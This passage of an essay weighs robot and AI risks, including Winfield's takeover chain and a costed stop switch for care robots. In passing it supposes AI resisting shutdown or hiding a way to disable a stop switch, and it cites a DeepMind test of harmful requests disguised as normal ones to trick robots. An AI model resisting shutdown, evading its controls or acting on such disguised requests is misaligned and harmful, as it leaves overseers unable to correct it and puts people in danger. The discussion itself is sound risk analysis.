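Mistreatment is the least distant worry. Several forms of it are already possible, though robots that harm people out of contempt remain speculative. A care home could already leave its residents alone with existing robots. People can also try to trick robots into causing harm. 凤凰网科技 describes a new DeepMind test that contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of these, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. Even at the higher rate, someone who tried 200 equally good tricks could expect one to work.

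Human obsolescence is harder to date, because it happens one task at a time. Robots are close to taking over the job of sorting brackets, but apparently not that of loading a washing machine. Desk workers have more to fear from AI systems than from robots, at least for now. Perceived obsolescence could come sooner, if employers stop hiring because they expect too much of robots. The extreme version, in which nobody needs anyone for anything, would require machines to replace friends and parents too, and success rates on household tasks don't show whether people would let them.

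### What roboticists thought in the 2010s

Many roboticists used to think a robot takeover was too remote to be worth discussing. In a 2014 blog post, Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuums, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the much harder job of building a machine with a mind and a will.

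Alan Winfield, who helped write the British principles of robotics, gave a more detailed argument in the Observer the same year. In his account, people would first have to build AI equal to a human. The AI would then have to understand how it worked and use this understanding to make itself superintelligent. Next, it would have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to shut it down. Winfield concluded that the risk was improbable but not impossible.

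A chain like this is less reassuring than it sounds. If each of the five steps had an even chance of happening once the previous steps had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3 per cent chance (½⁵). Few people would board a plane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing. If the first step became certain, the figure would double to about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Winfield may have thought that some steps were much less likely. But "improbable" can mean anything from one in twenty to one in a billion, and those odds call for very different precautions.

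Brooks and Winfield were also thinking of a particular kind of takeover, and their objections hardly apply to the gradual kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require malice.

Brooks's caution has held up better for robots' bodies than for their software. Twelve years later, the best models still fail at dishes and laundry in a simulation. But they can follow instructions in ordinary language, write their own control programs and learn from a few practice runs, so "a few hundred years" now looks far too confident. If he made a mistake, it was giving such a long timeline without much evidence about how fast the software would improve. Predicting a takeover date from Playground's three months of rapid progress would be a similar mistake in the other direction.

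### When an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known criticism of ethical debates about far-off technology in 2007. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which some enthusiasts expected to end scarcity. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* explains that he objected to writers who suppose a technology *might* be possible, work out what would follow if it were, and then tell people to start preparing for those consequences as though the technology were no longer hypothetical.

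The same thing can happen with robots:

1. If robots could do every job, nobody would earn a wage.
2. People without wages would need another income.
3. So governments must start replacing wages now.

The first two steps are reasonable, but they don't support the third without some evidence that robots will be able to do every job, and roughly when. Nordmann thought this kind of argument was harmful as well as invalid, because talking about how to prepare for something makes it seem inevitable even though nobody has tested whether it is likely. He also thought people have a limited supply of ethical concern and shouldn't waste it on "incredible futures" while present developments need their attention.

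He would prefer people to ask whether current trends are likely to continue and whether anyone can change them. People can investigate those questions because they are about the present and the past. For example, engineers could study why robots' success rate on XDOF's tasks doubled in two months, and whether the remaining tasks are harder in ways that will slow progress.

Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, calling the complaint about speculation "a red herring". She argues that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and some of our most important ethical projects would be impossible. She also points out that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

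Both seem partly right. Nordmann has identified a real mistake, dropping the "if", but people can imagine the future without making it. Someone who says there is a 2 per cent chance that robots will replace most workers within ten years, and that preparing would be worth a small expense, has kept the "if". Some speculation is also more useful than other speculation. Urueña (2022) distinguishes four ways of anticipating the future and objects that Nordmann overlooked how much they differ. A hospital, for example, can plan for a day without its robots to find weaknesses it has now, without predicting that the day will come.

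### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for good evidence also has a practical drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while few people depend on it, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

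His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and knew how to deal with it, but they could not see how cars would reshape cities until it was too late to rebuild the cities cheaply.

Regulators can still restrict Waymo's cars easily. If self-driving lorries delivered most of a country's food, an order to keep them off the freeways could empty the shops within days, so a regulator would hesitate to give it even after a serious fault. The country would have the same legal power that California had over Waymo, but would find it much harder to use.

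Collingridge's dilemma doesn't show that people should act on any particular fear. The royal commission could have worried about something worse than dust and still have guessed wrong. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken. This advice is more compatible with Nordmann's criticism than it first appears, because keeping decisions reversible doesn't require a forecast. For example, a city that keeps some human drivers is better prepared for a takeover, a software fault, a bankrupt supplier or a change of mind.

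But the city has to pay the drivers, and adding a safeguard against every possible regret would leave people with very little new technology.

### Do takeover stories distract people from present harms?

Several critics think talk of takeover distracts from the people AI is already harming. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the existing dangers. An article in Noema similarly complains that such talk distracts regulators, the public and researchers. Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) reports that a *Nature* editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

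One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

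People who read the frightening headlines rated AI's ability to cause existential harm higher than people who had read nothing, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, which included bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Reliable after correction? |
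|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How much they would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| How much they would matter | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will seem to succeed by chance, so the results need to be corrected for multiple tests. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the claim that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, and it didn't appear again in Study 3, which had more participants. In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

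These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. They don't show whether the same is true of newspapers, research funders or parliaments, which have to divide limited money and time between subjects such as superintelligence and care homes. The experiments also didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. Hoes herself is cautious, saying in a University of Zurich summary that discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

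Policymakers have sometimes tried to consider both immediate and distant risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate issues, while a committee accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Price thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of risk, because the same institutions will have to govern both. This is plausible for robots, since an inspector with the power to examine a care robot's software could look for a fault that injures patients and for a hidden way to disable the stop switch.

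### The cost of too much fear

Fear of machines can do harm even if it distracts nobody. In *Robophobia* (2022), the law professor Andrew Woods argues that people are biased against machines that make decisions, and that this bias causes deaths. He uses "robot" broadly, to include algorithms. He points out that people accept enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines, and often prefer a human who performs worse. It would be a mistake, for example, to reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident.

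Waymo's figures suggest how much harm delay could cause. Suppose human drivers in a city have 1,000 injury crashes a year. If self-driving cars replaced all those drivers and had 82 per cent fewer such crashes, each year of delay would mean 820 additional crashes. Someone who blocked the cars because they reminded people of *The Terminator* would share responsibility for the resulting injuries.

The 820 is probably too high, because Waymo's cars have driven mostly in places the company chose. An average of past crashes can also miss the risk that a million cars running the same software will make the same mistake on the same morning, which a million people rarely do. Several of Waymo's cars drove into the closed stretch of freeway. A regulator who worries about a rare fleet-wide fault is therefore not necessarily biased, even if the cars have been safer so far.

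People may also want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to performance. Heyns thought a person should answer for each killing even if a robot would make fewer mistakes, and this isn't a bias that better statistics would correct. Woods's argument is strongest where everybody wants the same result, such as fewer crashes, where the results are easy to count, and where people can go back to the old way if something goes wrong. City driving meets these conditions fairly well.

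### A sum about hospital robots

Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told investigators they had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

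People can use this rule to decide when to pay attention, but to decide how much to spend, they need to compare costs. Suppose a national health service is about to buy 10,000 care robots. Adding a manual mode and a stop switch that no software update can disable would cost £200 per robot, or £2 million in total. If the health service finds later that it needs these features, refitting the robots would cost £50 million.

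The expected cost of waiting is the cost of the refit multiplied by the chance of needing it. This may be too optimistic, because the need might become clear only after a disaster. Suppose that, in half the cases where a refit is needed, the warning is an accident or attack that does £1 billion of harm, and the health service still has to refit the robots. If the need arises, waiting would then cost £550 million on average (£50 million for the refit plus half of £1 billion).

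| Chance of needing the safeguard | Expected cost of waiting if the warning always comes in time | Expected cost of waiting if half the warnings come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | £0.05 million | £0.55 million |
| 1 per cent | £0.5 million | £5.5 million |
| 5 per cent | £2.5 million | £27.5 million |
| 20 per cent | £10 million | £110 million |

Paying £2 million for the safeguard now makes sense if the expected cost of waiting is higher. The chance of needing it has to be above 4 per cent if warnings always come in time, but only above about 0.4 per cent if half of them come too late. So whether people could correct a mistake in time can matter more than how likely they think the mistake is.

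Now suppose that officials want to postpone the robots for a year, which would prevent the same problem but cost £40 million in nurses' back injuries and patients' falls. The delay would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 80 per cent, or above about 7 per cent if half the warnings come too late. At 5 per cent, the switch is worth its cost in both columns and the delay is not worth it in either, so the same risk can justify a cheap precaution without justifying an expensive one.

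Distance in time matters less than one might expect. If the refit were 20 years away and money set aside now earned 3 per cent a year, £50 million then would be worth about £28 million today. That would raise the break-even point in the more optimistic case from 4 to about 7 per cent. A safeguard that worked only half the time would raise it from 4 to 8 per cent, so testing the switch is at least as important as estimating when the refit will happen.

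The calculation is least useful for the most extreme scenarios. If someone treats the end of humanity as infinitely bad, any precaution seems worthwhile as long as the probability is above zero. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over the money. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to probabilities that high, but researchers' guesses about something that has never happened are weak evidence for an exact number. Extreme precautions can also have disastrous results, as Sledge's did in Williamson's story.

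Fear of a takeover should change the health service's decision if it leads someone to notice a cheap safeguard that everyone had overlooked, or to find evidence that moves the probability past the break-even point. Greater fear alone is not a reason to change it. The fear also makes no difference when a precaution is worth taking anyway. For example, hospitals need some staff who can lift a patient without a robot in case of a power cut, so a manager who thinks a robot takeover is absurd has as much reason to train them as one who fears it.
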